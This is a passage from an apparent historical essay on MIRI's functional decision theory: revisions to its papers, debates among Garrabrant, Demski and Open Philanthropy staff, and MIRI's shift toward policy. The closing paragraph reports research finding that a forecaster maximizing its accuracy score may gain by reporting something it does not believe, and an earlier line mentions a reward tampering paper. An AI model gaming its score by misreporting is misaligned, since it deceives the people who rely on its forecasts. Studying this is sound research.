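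MIRI also changed how it introduced the subject. Purdue University's *Dawn or Doom* lists a talk in which Soares, then a research fellow, asked for a theory of rationality "that we would want a superintelligence to use". The 2014 report opened with the danger of a superintelligent system making a bad decision. *Functional Decision Theory* instead opens with the dispute between CDT and EDT, and offers a better account of rational choice for anyone. It credits Joyce with influencing the theory, cites Ahmed for cases in which EDT beats CDT, and names Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier as people who had explored similar ideas. This was partly a return to an older approach, since Yudkowsky's 2010 paper had also begun with the philosophers' dispute.

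Soares and Levinstein made one substantive change between the two versions of the Damascus paper. In 2017 they reasoned that an accurate predictor must be running an algorithm very like the agent's. The journal version requires only that the prediction depend on the agent's algorithm in some way, and adds a case where the prediction doesn't. In that case, 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour. Under FDT, a blue-eyed agent who knows this should take both boxes. Demski gave the same answer to MacAskill's example of a predictor who looks only at nationality.

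The papers are less clear about whether an FDT agent updates on what she sees. Suppose the homeowner in the blackmail puzzle has a 50% chance of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. In the journal version, she imagines paying $1,000 with or without termites, so paying leaves her $1,000 worse off on average. In MIRI's announcement, she compares policies. If her policy is to pay, a letter comes only when there are no termites, so the policy costs her $500 on average. She should refuse on either calculation, but only the second is updateless. The 2017 version merely mentions in a footnote that its authors' favoured theory has "a few more important differences" from CDT, and refers readers to Dai.

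### Disagreements within MIRI

MIRI's researchers did not all agree on what FDT was. In about August 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI posted *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation that he and his colleagues Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski had with Joe Carlsmith and Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded MIRI. Ben Pace of LessWrong also took part.

Garrabrant divided the subject into three questions. Is an agent an algorithm or a physical object? Should it evaluate its options as EDT does, by conditioning on them, or by asking what they would bring about? And should it update on its observations before choosing? He thought *Functional Decision Theory* was mostly about the first question, which most decision theorists had never considered. Demski thought nearly everyone who had studied the first question closely agreed on it, but that the other two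 were "live debates".

Garrabrant called EDT "obviously philosophically correct", though he added that CDT was better suited to agents with flawed beliefs, which all real agents have. Soares and Levinstein had called EDT "fatally flawed". The two views are closer than they sound, because Garrabrant leaned towards an updateless kind of EDT. In the blackmail puzzle, being disposed to pay is no evidence about termites before any letter arrives. An evidentialist who chooses her policy at that point expects to lose $500,500 on average if she would pay and $500,000 if she would refuse, so she chooses to refuse. The puzzle is therefore an objection to updating, and it counts against EDT only when the two are combined.

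Demski thought that EDT and CDT agree more often than people realise, including in the smoking lesion problem. He described agents that learn from experience in Newcomb's problem. If the predictor foresees an agent's choice no better than the agent itself does, an EDT agent learns that its choice adds nothing to what it already knew about the opaque box, so it takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. If the predictor foresees the choice better than the agent does, the EDT agent learns to take one box. So does a CDT agent that learns about causes by experiment, because no experiment would show that its choice doesn't affect what is in the box.

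This is close to Price's 2011 account of causation, but nobody in the conversation mentions Price, and Demski may well have reached the idea independently.

Demski was also unsure about updatelessness, which requires an agent to judge policies by the beliefs it held before it learned anything. He doubted that real agents have a definite set of starting beliefs, and he did not know how much an agent should pretend to forget. At times he had thought the approach was "doomed" and that agents would need another reason to pay in counterfactual mugging.

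Beckstead raised the practical problem of how many votes you control in an election if your choice also settles the choices of people who sufficiently resemble you. Demski gave EDT's answer, that it depends on how strongly your decision correlates with theirs. A reader suggested starting with ten voters. Either each of them has a 60% chance of voting for your candidate, or each has a 40% chance, and both hypotheses are equally likely. If you vote for her, the first hypothesis becomes 60% likely, and each other voter has a 52% chance of voting for her. If you vote against her, that chance is 48%. Voting for her is therefore evidence of 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 extra votes as well as your own. On FDT those extra votes count only if the other voters' decisions depend on an algorithm like yours, which the example doesn't specify. Demski thought that in a real election you should usually count only your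 own vote, because so few voters reason this way.

Bensinger attributed some of the confusion to the paper's aim, which was to "begin to slowly bridge the inferential gap" between MIRI and mainstream philosophers. MIRI meant FDT to be updateless and to leave open the choice between EDT's method and CDT's. The paper presented a version that looked like CDT because that seemed easier to explain, and Bensinger thought it had failed to make clear that other versions were possible. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, had indeed been treating FDT as an updateless kind of CDT. Soares recalled that Dai, one of the theory's originators, declined to be a co-author partly because he disagreed with the paper's use of causal graphs to present it.

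### MIRI's view of academia, and its change of direction

MIRI did not expect its work to appeal to academics. When twelve reviewers assessed some of its recent papers on subjects other than decision theory for Open Philanthropy, one described the authors as smart but lacking "real computer science sensibilities". In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, Soares (2016) replied that MIRI deliberately chose questions, including those in decision theory, that did not suit established methods and were often "an awkward fit for academia". He wrote that using causal graphs to represent dependencies that aren't causal was a strange approach to a philosophical problem, but that it had helped MIRI find a rule that does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem and better than EDT in the medical problems.

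The conference did not change his reason for studying the subject. He found it worrying that nobody knew, even in principle, how to work out what would happen if an AI took each of its possible actions.

However, MIRI was already spending its time on other things. *2015 in review* (Malo, 2016) described growing interest in AI safety and plans for a larger research team. MIRI held three introductory workshops on decision theory between May and August 2015. No later workshop on its list has decision theory in its title, although participants discussed it at one in November 2016. Between August 2016 and April 2017, MIRI held four workshops on machine learning. In January 2024, it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because its leaders thought technical research was very unlikely to make AI safe in time. Their judgement was about how much time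 remained and didn't imply that the philosophers had been right or wrong about FDT.

### Kumar, Everitt and Treutlein

Ramana Kumar had worked with MIRI long before he spoke in Cambridge in 2017. He attended its workshops in Oxford in 2013 and Berkeley in 2016, and wrote a paper with Fallenstein on getting a theorem prover called HOL to reason about its own proofs. They wanted to encourage programmers to develop tools for checking systems that modify themselves. In September 2016 Soares reported that Kumar's follow-on project was going slowly because HOL needed more development. These contacts may have influenced Kumar's distinction between norms and procedures, but the Cambridge workshops cannot have introduced him to the problems MIRI studied.

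Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote the reward tampering paper with Kumar, Everitt and Hutter, had also attended MIRI workshops in 2015 and 2016. Kumar and Everitt later worked with colleagues at DeepMind on a causal definition of an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. That definition is relevant to MIRI's old complaint that nobody could say where in a causal graph the agent is.

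Treutlein continued to work with Oesterheld, including on forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. They and their colleagues showed that in such cases a forecaster trying to maximize its accuracy score may do better by reporting something it does not believe. Death in Damascus has a similar structure, since each prediction you make about your own choice gives you a reason to choose differently.
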